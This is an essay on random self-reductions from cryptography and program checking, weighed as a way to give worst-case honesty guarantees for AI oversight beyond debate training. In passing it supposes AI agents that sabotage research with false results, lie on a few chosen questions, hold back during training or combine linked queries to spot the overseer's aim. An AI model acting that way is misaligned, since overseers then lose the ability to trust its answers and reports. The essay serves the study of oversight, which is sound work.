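# Why natural-language questions lack the algebraic structure that random self-reductions require

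## What a random self-reduction is and why AI oversight wants one

A random self-reduction is a procedure that answers a chosen question by asking other questions of the same kind, drawn at random, and combining the answers. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where cryptographers used it in the early 1980s to show that certain problems are hard on almost all inputs if they are hard on any. From about 1990, computer scientists also used it to repair faulty programs, turning a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. People who supervise advanced AI systems have a similar problem. Their methods aim to show that a model answers most questions honestly, which is not enough for some uses.

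### The errors that debate training leaves over

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging a system more capable than its judges. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer could claim based on such training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent to do research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example with false results.

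The case rests on four claims. The first is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could raise its expected reward by changing its own policy. The second is that in any such equilibrium the model errs on at most a fraction ε′ of questions. The third is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat larger fraction ε, and the fourth is that the deployment can tolerate errors at that rate. Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with present techniques. One major gap is that nobody knows how to verify that a model has not held back from trying high-reward strategies during training.

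Even if all four claims held, the model would still make errors, because expected reward is an average over questions. A policy that lies on one question in 100,000 loses almost no expected reward and still counts as an approximate equilibrium. The developer therefore gets an average-case guarantee, which bounds the share of wrong answers on questions drawn from a stated distribution but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A worst-case guarantee would bound the chance of error on every question, including one chosen by an adversary or by the model itself.

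How much this matters depends on the stakes. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error does as much harm as the model could make it do. They argue that sabotage in their setting takes some minimum number of bad actions, more than the error rate allows before the developers reset the agent's sealed-off data centre. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and errs on one in a thousand. It then takes ten bad actions, which is tolerable if sabotage requires two hundred but disastrous if it requires only one. In a high-stakes setting, the claim that the deployment can absorb errors fails by definition. The claim that continued training holds the error rate down also fails, because retraining after a catastrophe comes too late. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings.

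In the safety case, a checker model debates the agent's finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if every debate comes out in its favour. This catches errors that vary from one debate to the next, but not an error the model makes about this paper every time. Repetition would help more if the model were asked different questions in each round and its answers still yielded the answer to the original question.

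*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol that offers another route to worst-case guarantees, whereas the protocol behind the safety case has average-case guarantees that hold for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Such guarantees assume that debaters play their best strategies. A trained model only approximates those strategies and is trained on a sample of questions, so training is likely to reintroduce some fraction of errors. A random self-reduction would address that fraction directly.

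### Definition and error bound

Let f be the function that assigns to each question x its right answer f(x). Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, give a general definition in two parts, both of which must run fast (in time polynomial in the length of x). One part takes x and a string r of random coin tosses and produces k queries q₁, …, q_k. The other, the recovery rule φ, takes x, r and the k answers and returns the answer to x:

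f(x) = φ(x, r, f(q₁), …, f(q_k))

This equation must hold for at least three quarters of all strings r, and in the cleanest reductions it holds for all of them. For each i, the probability distribution of q_i must also be the same for every x of a given length, so someone who saw only q_i would learn nothing about x except its length.

Multiplication by 7 modulo 101 (multiply, then keep the remainder after division by 101) is a small example. To find 7 × 3, a user picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and asks the program to multiply 40 and, separately, 3 − 40, which is 64 modulo 101. The right answers are 78 and 44, which add up to 122, or 21 modulo 101, and 21 is 7 × 3. Because the random number is equally likely to be any of the 101 possibilities, so is each query. The two queries together reveal the 3, since they sum to 3 modulo 101, but the definition permits this because it constrains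 only each query taken alone.

Suppose we replace f with a model P that is wrong on at most a fraction e of questions from each query distribution. The chance that P gets any particular query wrong is at most e, so the chance that it gets at least one of the k queries wrong is at most ke by the union bound, which holds even when the queries depend on one another. If all k answers are right, the recovery rule returns f(x), except on any strings r for which the rule itself fails. One run therefore fails with probability at most ke plus the share of such strings.

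To do better, repeat the whole procedure t times with fresh randomness and take the most common result. As long as ke is below one half, the right answer is the favourite in every run. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected value, then gives, for a recovery rule that never fails:

probability of a wrong final answer ≤ exp(−2t(½ − ke)²)

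With two queries per run and an error rate of 1%, 30 runs (60 questions) push the failure probability below one in a million. With ten queries per run, it takes 44 runs (440 questions). With fifty, ke reaches one half and the bound is useless, so a reduction that needs many queries also needs a model that makes few errors. *Lecture 2* (Rubinfeld and Chronis, 2006) gives the same argument for functions that satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) on a group, meaning a set with an operation that can always be undone, such as the integers modulo n under addition. Two queries per run are enough there, and each run succeeds at least three times in four even if the program is wrong on as many as one input in eight. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the reliability wanted.

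The bound does not depend on the chosen question x, which makes the tool attractive for oversight. P's errors may lie anywhere, even where a hostile designer would have put them. If a model gives false answers to exactly the hundred questions that matter, the bound still holds, because the model receives those questions only by chance. The safety case's worry about questions changing during deployment would also shrink, because the model receives draws from one fixed distribution whatever users want to know. All of this assumes that P is a fixed function from questions to answers. A developer would have to send the model each query in a separate session, since a model that received 40 and 64 together could add them up. The bound would not apply to a model that behaved differently after some date.

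Feigenbaum and Fortnow point out that if f has a random self-reduction, its average-case difficulty equals its worst-case difficulty, up to polynomial factors. So a class of questions in which typical cases are easy and a few are hopeless cannot have one. This bears on an objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check), and that oversight research should therefore centre on learning. The objection is a sound warning against demanding success on every instance of every problem, but it has less force where the worry is dishonesty, because a model may well lie on an easy question.

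### From encryption to self-correcting programs

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) contains the early model case. Take a number N that is the product of two secret primes. A number q is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder of some perfect square. A quick test rules out half of all candidates as non-residues. Exactly half of those that pass are residues, and nobody knew a fast way to tell which without the secret primes. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could guess right slightly more than half the time on random candidates could classify every candidate with near certainty. Their method multiplies q by random squares, so that each product is a random candidate that is a residue exactly when q is. One then counts how often the guesser answers "residue" for these products and compares that with how often it does so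 for random squares, which are always residues.

Each run here uses a single query, and the answer to that query is also the answer for q. This works only because every product has exactly the same status as q. In a one-query reduction of this kind, every query must be equivalent to the original question. Other reductions don't require this. In the multiplication example, neither 40 nor 64 is equivalent to 3, and neither answer is 21. Someone who comes to the subject from language can easily miss that equivalence isn't always required, because the obvious way to vary a question is to reword it.

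A reduction that makes one query and returns its answer unchanged also falls short of the full definition. If the query had the same distribution for every x, and its answer were always the answer to x, then every x would have the same answer. The products of Goldwasser and Micali depend on x only through whether q is a residue, so they have to compare the guesser's answers on these products with its record on known squares. A known non-residue that passes the quick test removes this dependence. The reduction tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, also multiplies by that non-residue. The query is then uniform over all the candidates, and the recovery rule reverses the guess if the coin landed heads.

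Formal definitions came later. Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit the first definition to Martín Abadi, Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian, who allowed one random query. Feigenbaum, Sampath Kannan and Noam Nisan extended it to several correlated queries. Feigenbaum and Fortnow dropped the requirement that queries be uniformly distributed and allowed adaptive reductions, in which a query may depend on earlier answers.

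*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993; first presented in 1990) applied the idea to software. A self-tester estimates how often a program is right. A self-corrector calls a mostly correct program on random inputs and returns the right answer on any input with high probability. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam, 2021) gives the exact standard: given any program that is right on all but a fraction ε of inputs of some length, the corrector must be right on each input of that length with probability at least 3/4. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes running the tester first and the corrector afterwards. In AI oversight, debate training would serve as the self-tester, since it is meant to establish an error rate, but nothing serves as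 the self-corrector.

Every random self-reduction yields a self-corrector, and Holenstein and Künzler (2018), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, treat the random self-reduction as a special case of self-correction. In general, a self-corrector only has to work for every program with a low enough error rate, and its queries may reveal something about x. So even if some kind of question has no random self-reduction, it may still have a self-corrector.

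*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (Erata, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) uses random self-reductions to protect encryption hardware against attackers who force errors with voltage glitches. The device runs operations such as modular multiplication several times on randomised inputs and takes a majority vote. For four decades, people found new reductions by hand, until *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. Its system, in which language models propose the query functions, found reductions for 64 of 80 test functions, and a simpler version found the first known reduction for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. All 80 are mathematical functions, from arithmetic and logarithms to neural-network activations. The search fits algebraic relations between values of one function, so it needs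 values that are numbers or behave like them.

### Four demands and a thesis

For oversight, the error bound places four demands on a kind of question.

1. An algebraic rule must link the answers, because the recovery step has to compute f(x) from the answers to other questions.
2. The overseer must be able to sample queries at random, with the same distribution whatever x is, because otherwise the model's errors could cluster on just the queries that a particular x produces.
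3. Each question must have an exact meaning and one right answer, because the recovery rule is an equation and cannot hold between answers that are open to interpretation.
4. The queries must follow the training distribution, because the developer established the error rate e there and the bound needs e for the queries that the model actually receives.

Multiplication modulo 101 can meet all of these requirements, provided that the developer measured the program's errors on uniformly random inputs. Buhl and colleagues have in mind other kinds of questions, such as which rule should decide what a computer-using agent keeps in its cache. No one has published a set of random questions whose answers can be combined to answer that one. The thesis is that natural-language questions lack the algebraic structure a recovery rule needs, so more than a lack of ingenuity is responsible.

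Nobody appears to have proved that natural language cannot have a random self-reduction, so the claim remains a thesis. A general proof would have to exclude trivial cases. If the overseer can work out f(x) unaided, the recovery rule can ignore the model's answers and still satisfy the definition. Erata, Chiu and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring the rule to run faster than any computation of f. The interesting questions are those the overseer cannot answer alone, and they vary. Some have exact meanings but no known way to combine their answers. Others have answers that combine neatly, but the model was never trained on the combined question. The thesis therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of question, by finding which of the demands fails.

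## Modular arithmetic, polynomials and group products, where the method works

Random self-reductions succeed mostly in algebra, so they are easiest to understand there. Linear functions, polynomials and products of group elements have exact meanings and one right answer for each input, so they already meet the requirement for exactness. The remaining tasks are to make the queries uniformly random, whatever the input, and to find a rule that recovers f(x) from the answers.

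### Linear functions

The multiplication by 7 modulo 101 worked because it is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. A close variant works for any linear function f on the integers modulo n. Draw r uniformly from 0 to n − 1, ask for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The recovery rule is the definition of linearity, rearranged. The query r is uniform because the user drew it uniformly. The query x + r is also uniform. Subtraction undoes addition, so for any value z, exactly one r, namely z − x, makes x + r equal z. Every z therefore has probability 1/n, whatever x is.

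Without the wrap-around, the distribution of the second query depends on x. Suppose r runs from 0 to 100 and the user adds without reducing modulo 101. The second query lies between 3 and 103 for x = 3, and between 50 and 150 for x = 50. A program that failed only on numbers above 103 would never fail on that query for x = 3, but would fail on it about half the time for x = 50. A larger range for r makes the two distributions more alike but never identical, and there is no uniform distribution over all whole numbers.

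Some of the arithmetic in encryption is linear in this sense. Erata and colleagues apply their software-only countermeasure to the number theoretic transform, a linear map used in Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Because the device works only on values that are individually random, its power consumption reveals much less about the secret. Leakage fell by two orders of magnitude across the operations they protected.

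Multiplying two numbers is not linear in the pair, but it is linear in each factor, and four queries are enough:

xy = (x + r)(y + s) − r(y + s) − (x + r)s + rs

The program does the four multiplications, and the user only adds and subtracts. Each of the four queries is uniform over all n² pairs, so the method works wherever the errors are, as long as the program is wrong on fewer than one pair in eight.

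Addition is more awkward. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of inputs. Their wrapper computes x + y by drawing a random u and using P to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. Each of the three calls can fail 15% of the time, so a run fails at most 45% of the time, which is just low enough for a majority vote over repeated runs.

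Unlike the other reductions, this wrapper requires the errors to fall on inputs chosen independently at random. Its first call always has x as the first input, so that call can use only n of the n² possible pairs. If n is 1,000, a designer can make P wrong on every sum that begins with x, which is only 0.1% of all additions, and the wrapper will then fail on x almost every time. Randomly scattered errors are very unlikely to be concentrated in this way. This is why the bound in Goldwasser and colleagues' example has two terms. The first, e^(−Ω(s)), shrinks as the number of repetitions s grows. The second, e^(−Ω(n)), covers the chance of an unlucky scattering, which repetition does not reduce.

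A user could spread the queries over all pairs by shifting x and y by two independent random numbers, but this requires addition, and a user who can add reliably doesn't need P. For multiplication, the same shift is worthwhile because adding takes less computation than multiplying.

Much more is possible if the errors are scattered at random. In *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, Nareddy and Mishra (2025) corrupt just under half of the entries, chosen at random, in the complete list of correct answers to a problem. For many standard NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and finding cliques (sets of points in a network that are all linked to each other), they give a fast procedure that recovers every answer, except with exponentially small probability over the choice of corrupted entries.

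One of their examples shows why this does not help against errors that follow a pattern. A random network of n points almost never contains a clique of n/2 points, so a program that always answers "no" is right on nearly all random networks. It is wrong on exactly the networks that do contain such a clique, and nobody could identify those networks from its answers. A dishonest model would resemble this program more than random noise, since it has reasons to lie about some questions and not others.

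### Polynomials and the permanent

The subtraction rule fails when f is nonlinear. For f(x) = x², the difference f(x + r) − f(r) is x² + 2xr rather than x². Polynomials obey a different rule: d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d or less, just as two points determine a straight line.

Let f be a polynomial of degree d over the integers modulo a prime p, with p larger than d + 1. Fix x, draw r at random, and consider g(t) = f(x + tr) as t varies. This is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and g(0) is f(x). The user asks for g(1), g(2), …, g(d + 1), which are the values of f at x + r, x + 2r, …, x + (d + 1)r, and extrapolates back to t = 0. For d = 2 the extrapolation is

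f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

and for higher degrees the coefficients are again binomial coefficients with alternating signs.

Take f(x) = x² + 3x + 1 modulo 11, with x = 4 and r = 5. The queries are 9, 14 and 19, which reduce to 9, 3 and 8. The correct values of f at these points are 10, 8 and 1. The rule gives 3 × 10 − 3 × 8 + 1 = 7, which matches f(4) = 29 ≡ 7 modulo 11.

Each query is uniform because the user could undo both the multiplication by t and the addition of x that produced it. Undoing the multiplication requires a field, a set in which one can divide by anything except zero. Modulo 12, which is not prime, 2r is always even, so the query x + 2r would always have the same parity as x and would reveal whether x is even or odd.

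The coefficients 3, −3 and 1 are the same for every quadratic, so a user can run the procedure knowing only that f has degree at most two. With a single variable, the method has limited value, because three correct answers determine the quadratic and the user then no longer needs the program. The method becomes valuable when the polynomial has many variables and is too large to work out by hand.

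The permanent of a matrix is the classic case. For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. For an n by n matrix, it is the sum of all products of n entries with one entry from each row and no two from the same column. The permanent of a 20 by 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make determinants quick to compute, but nobody has found comparable shortcuts for the permanent.

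The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in the matrix's n² entries, since every term multiplies n entries. Richard Lipton pointed out in 1991 that this gives it a random self-reduction. The reduction finds the permanent of a matrix A modulo p by drawing a matrix R with random entries, asking for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, …, A + (n + 1)R, and extrapolating to A. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and R has rows (5, 1) and (0, 7), the three query matrices have permanents 9, 1 and 8 modulo 11. Extrapolating gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 1 + 8 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11. This matches the permanent of A computed directly, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

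Lipton's work was about testing programs, but the reduction also has consequences for how hard the permanent is to compute. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a fast program were right on all but a small enough share of matrices modulo p, the reduction would turn it into a fast randomised program for every matrix.

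Making n + 1 queries requires an error rate below 1 in 2(n + 1), or 1 in 42 for n = 20. Extra queries can raise this limit. For example, a user who asks for seven points of a quadratic instead of three can identify the quadratic even if two of the answers are wrong. The right quadratic passes through at least five of the seven points. Any other quadratic agrees with it in at most two places, so it can pass through at most two right answers and two wrong ones.

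In general, querying N points allows recovery from up to (N − d − 1)/2 wrong answers, and a run fails with probability at most 2eN/(N − d − 1), where e is the error rate. As N grows, this bound approaches 2e, whatever the degree d. With 210 queries instead of 21, the reduction for the 20 by 20 permanent tolerates an error rate of 22%, provided that p is larger than 210. Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan built such correctors in 1992, using decoding methods from error-correcting codes. A reduction with many queries therefore needs a very accurate program only if its rule lacks this redundancy.

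In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's conjecture that no polynomial-size circuit of additions, multiplications and constants can compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) on the size of a circuit for the permanent, and OpenAI proved one of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both bounds exceed every polynomial but are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

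The proofs apply to all fields except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Lipton's reduction still works there if the field is large enough and the user multiplies R by distinct nonzero field elements instead of by 1, 2 and 3. The reduction therefore works both over fields where the permanent is hard to compute and over fields where it is easy.

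Polynomials also matter outside arithmetic, because any yes/no function of a fixed number of bits agrees with some polynomial on all its inputs. But the program would then have to compute the polynomial at points that are not inputs to the function.

### Products in a group

The elements of a group need not be numbers, and the order of combining them may matter. For example, the six rearrangements of three cards in a row form a group, where multiplying two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns XYZ into YZX, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ZXY.

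The task is to find the product of a list g₁, g₂, …, g_n. The user draws n + 1 random elements h₀, h₁, …, h_n and replaces each g_i by h_(i−1)⁻¹ g_i h_i, where the superscript marks the inverse, the element that undoes h_(i−1). In the product of the new list, each h_i is followed at once by its own inverse, so all the inner ones cancel:

h₀⁻¹ g₁ h₁ · h₁⁻¹ g₂ h₂ · … · h_(n−1)⁻¹ g_n h_n = h₀⁻¹ (g₁ g₂ … g_n) h_n

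The user asks for the product of the new list, then multiplies the answer by h₀ on the left and by the inverse of h_n on the right to get the product of the original list.

In the card example, let g₁ swap the first two cards and g₂ swap the last two. Suppose the random draws make h₀ and h₂ both "swap the last two" and h₁ "swap the outer two". The replacements are then "swap the first two, then swap the outer two". The right answer to this query is ZXY, or "move the last card to the front". The user then swaps the last two cards, moves the last card to the front and swaps the last two again. This turns XYZ into YZX, the same result as g₁ followed by g₂.

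This reduction needs only one query, which is a different question with a different answer. The new list is equally likely to be any list of length n because every group element has an inverse. For any fixed h₀ and any target list, exactly one h₁ produces the first target element, then exactly one h₂ produces the second, and so on. The user also has little work to do, because each replacement involves only three elements and all n can be done in parallel. The program does the long chain of multiplications, in which each step depends on the one before.

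*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to prove that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, cannot do certain tasks without a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. The paper credits the randomisation to a 2013 paper by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. A transformer that answers at once sends its input through a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps does not grow with the length of the question. This makes it what circuit theorists call a shallow circuit. The paper studies the task of multiplying a list of elements of A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects (those made up of an even number of swaps). Its only unproved assumption, a slightly stronger form of a standard conjecture, is that every shallow circuit gets at least one list wrong once the lists are long enough.

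Getting one list wrong is a weak limitation, but he and colleagues prove that it implies a much stronger one. For any constant k and all large enough n, no shallow circuit is right on a uniformly random list of length n with probability more than 1/60 + 1/n^k, where 1/60 is the success rate of guessing.

The proof uses self-correction in reverse. If a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists, wrapping it in the reduction would make it do slightly better than guessing on every list. A majority vote over repeated runs would not be enough to identify the right answer, because with so small an advantage some wrong answer might come up more often. But if the circuit's answer to the query is off by a group element ε, the recovered answer is off by h₀ ε h₀⁻¹, and the frequency of each such discrepancy does not depend on the original list. He and colleagues therefore store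 a table of these frequencies, run the wrapped circuit many times, count how often each of the 60 answers appears, and pick the candidate for which the counts fit the table.

Only one candidate fits because A₅ is a simple group: its elements cannot be sorted into classes whose products are predictable from the classes alone. If two candidates fitted equally well, the frequencies would be nearly flat, which would contradict the assumed advantage over guessing. The wrapper is itself shallow, and He and colleagues show that a single fixed set of its random choices works for every list. The result is a shallow circuit that is right on every list, which contradicts the assumption that no such circuit exists.

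The argument fails for S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, because its elements fall into two such classes, odd and even. A shallow circuit can count the odd permutations in a list to find the class of the product, then guess among the 60 permutations in that class. This makes it right twice as often as blind guessing.

The result depends just as much on the distribution of inputs. If nearly all lists contain at most three elements other than the identity, a shallow circuit can find those elements and multiply them. He and colleagues show that the circuit is then correct on all but a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of inputs drawn this way, although it must still fail on some list. A developer who tested the circuit on such lists would see an almost perfect record. Using it in the reduction would still be a mistake, because the reduction queries uniformly random lists, on which the circuit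 does no better than guessing. The problem fully satisfies the other three demands, so the reduction fails here only because the fourth is not met.

Experiments support the theory. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write down each running product were right on every list of up to 128 elements. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the running products, their accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, compared with 1.67% for guessing. Models trained without writing down the products could handle short lists, and deeper models could handle longer ones. Accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while an eight-layer model still reached 88.6% at 64.

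He and colleagues also tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, on the problem in ordinary language. They named 60 orientations of an object, explained what each rotation does to each one, and asked for the final orientation after a series of rotations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model they tested was right on 62% of series of four rotations and 29% of series of eight. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3%.

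The group structure makes an accuracy of 29% usable for oversight, even though the union bound requires an error rate below one half. Because h₀ is random and independent of the model's error ε, the discrepancy h₀ ε h₀⁻¹ is equally likely to be any conjugate of ε, and every non-identity element of A₅ has at least twelve conjugates. Each wrong answer therefore appears in at most 71/12, or about 6%, of runs, while the right answer appears in 29%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 700 runs would reduce the chance that the most common answer is wrong to less than one in a million, for any series of eight rotations. This result is calculated from the measured accuracy and has not been tested by experiment. It assumes that the 29%, measured on 200 series, holds for uniformly random ones.

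So a question in plain English can have a random self-reduction. The Qwen3 prompt has one because its words stand for elements of a group and the answer is their product, and the English wording has no effect on this.

### Hard problems that may turn out easy

Cryptographers value random self-reductions because a code is secure only if it is hard to break for a typical key. The simplest example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x from the value g^x in a group made up of the powers of one element g. We multiply g^x by g^r for a random r, ask a solver for the exponent of the result, which is x + r, and subtract r. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 11 run through all the nonzero numbers. To find the exponent of 9, we can choose r = 7 and multiply 9 by 2⁷ to get 8. The solver returns 3, since 8 = 2³, and we compute 3 − 7 = −4, which is equivalent to 6 because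 the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps. This is correct, since 2⁶ = 64, which is 9 modulo 11.

The user can also check the answer by raising g to that power, so no vote is needed. A solver that succeeded on only 1% of random values would solve any chosen value after about a hundred attempts.

In the autumn of 2026, the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem came into doubt for elliptic curves, which much of today's encryption uses. According to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo, 2026), a preprint by researchers in Bochum gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) on curves over b-bit prime fields. Earlier general methods took exponential time, about 2¹²⁸ operations for the widely used curve P-256. The preprint gives no concrete operation count for P-256, and nobody has publicly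 recovered a private key with the algorithm. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) mentions rumours of a more practical attack. The reduction still holds, because it is an identity about exponents. If discrete logarithms become easier in some group, the reduction makes every instance in that group easier too.

The lattice problem called learning with errors also has a random self-reduction. A solver sees many random vectors a, each with a number b = a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error, and has to find the secret vector s. The user picks a uniformly random vector t and adds a·t to each b, which produces a valid instance with the secret s + t. This new secret is uniformly random, and the user subtracts t from the solver's answer to recover s. Miklós Ajtai proved a deeper result in 1996, when he reduced the hardest instances of some lattice problems to random instances of another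 one. This is a worst-case to average-case reduction but not a self-reduction, because it reduces to a different problem.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, for the structured versions of learning with errors that several encryption standards rely on. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that these versions can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He later qualified this, saying that the running time is n^(O(log n)) when the rank of the lattice (one measure of its size) is fixed, but exponential in a polynomial of that rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

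The practical standards remain unbroken. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation against them than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Anthropic reported no faster attack for ordinary computers, and no faster attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. The shift from s to s + t works in both the structured and unstructured versions, so the reduction doesn't indicate which is safer. Easier problems would help an overseer, since self-correction only helps with questions the model can usually answer.

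## Yes/no questions joined by "exactly one of these is true"

The strongest objection to the thesis that natural-language questions lack algebraic structure is that ordinary statements have an algebra. Any two statements p and r combine into a third, "exactly one of p and r is true", which logicians call the exclusive or of p and r and write as p ⊕ r. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether p is true and asks a model about r and about p ⊕ r. If the right answer about p ⊕ r is "no", p and r are both true or both false, so p has the same answer as r. If it is "yes", p has the opposite answer to r.

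With 1 for true, 0 for false and T(p) for the truth value of p, the rule is

T(p) = T(p ⊕ r) ⊕ T(r)

where ⊕ between truth values means addition modulo 2. This is the recovery rule for linear functions, since adding and subtracting are the same thing modulo 2.

"And" would not work, because when r is false, "p and r" is false whether or not p is true, so the two answers don't determine p. In only four of the sixteen possible truth tables for a pair of statements do the truth values of r and the compound always determine p. Two of these are p and its negation, which don't depend on r. The other two are exclusive or and its negation, "both or neither".

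The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* (2002) gives the general theory. If two statements count as the same when each logically implies the other, the resulting equivalence classes form a Boolean algebra, a structure with operations for "and", "or" and "not". Every Boolean algebra becomes a ring with exclusive or (⊕) as addition and "and" as multiplication, so statements form a group under ⊕. Contradictions are the zero of this group, and every statement is its own inverse because "exactly one of p and p is true" is a contradiction. If the group is finite and r is uniformly random, p ⊕ r is also uniformly random.

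These results are proved and hold for statements about any subject, including whether an AI agent has falsified a result, as long as each statement is definitely true or false. Yes/no questions therefore satisfy the requirement for an algebraic rule, and the difficulties have other causes.

### What the written question gives away

The group's elements are equivalence classes of statements, but a model reads the particular sentence used to express one. For example, the query "Exactly one of the following is true: the agent falsified its results; Lima is the capital of Peru" contains the statement about the agent word for word. A model that lies whenever a question mentions the agent's results can lie here too, even if the overseer chose the statement about Lima at random. The distribution of the written query depends on p, the statement about the agent, so the error bound does not apply.

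Researchers who join questions in practice deliberately keep the originals visible. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) combines yes/no forecasting questions logically to test whether a model's forecasts are consistent. The language model that writes the joined question is prompted to include all the information from both originals, since the forecaster will not see them separately. The prompts also include a warning that people use "and" and "or" ambiguously. For example, "Will A or B happen?" can sound like a request to say which one. Numbering the conditions removes the ambiguity but leaves p just as visible.

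To hide p, the overseer would need a normal form, which is a single standard wording for each set of equivalent statements. Then equivalent results of p ⊕ r would be worded the same way, whichever p and r produced them. One normal form lists the combinations of truth values of n basic facts that make the statement true. For the two facts "it is raining" and "it is cold", the exclusive or becomes "it is raining and not cold, or it is cold and not raining". There are 2ⁿ combinations, and a statement can include or leave out each one, so n facts give 2^(2ⁿ) inequivalent statements.

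A random statement includes about half of the combinations, so listing them takes about 512 entries for ten facts and about half a million for twenty, with each entry covering every fact. A cleverer notation would not help, because there are far fewer short texts than statements. In any notation, at eight bits per character, fewer than one in a thousand of the statements about twenty facts fit into less than about 131,000 characters. For thirty facts, the figure is about 134 million characters.

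The normal form is also hard to compute. A statement is a contradiction exactly when its list is empty, so a fast general method for finding normal forms would also solve satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. If there is no limit on the number of basic facts, as in ordinary language, there are infinitely many inequivalent statements and no uniform distribution over them, just as there is none over the whole numbers.

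### Parity questions about a fixed list of facts

There are so many statements because "and" and "or" can combine the facts in so many ways. Exclusive or alone produces far fewer. From m facts it gives at most 2^m statements, one for each subset S of the facts, of the form "an odd number of the statements in S are true". These parity statements themselves form a group under exclusive or. Each has a short standard wording that lists the members of S in a fixed order, and we can draw one at random by tossing a coin for each fact to decide whether it belongs to S.

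To find out whether one statement is true, the overseer draws a random subset S of the statements and asks whether an odd number of those in S are true. The overseer then asks the same question about S with the chosen statement added, or removed if S already contained it. The correct answers to the two questions differ exactly when the chosen statement is true.

For example, suppose the list contains "Lima is the capital of Peru", "helium is a metal", "the Danube flows into the Black Sea" and "the agent's results are genuine", and the coins select the statements about helium and the Danube. Exactly one of those is true, so the right answer is "yes". The overseer then adds the statement about the agent's results. If the right answer changes to "no", the results are genuine.

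Exactly one of the two queries contains the chosen fact, but each query on its own is equally likely to be any of the 2^m subsets. So a model that receives only one of them cannot determine which fact the overseer chose.

In *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (2004), Trevisan describes this method as a way to read the Hadamard code, an error-correcting code that stores m bits as the parities of all their subsets. He traces the idea to Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. If a fraction δ < 1/4 of the stored parities is wrong, each attempt recovers the chosen bit with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is high enough for a majority vote over repeated attempts to work. The same pair of queries lets a user look up one bit in a database held by two servers that don't communicate, without either server learning which bit. Trevisan writes about codes, so applying the method to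 facts put to an AI model is only an illustration, and no experiment supports it.

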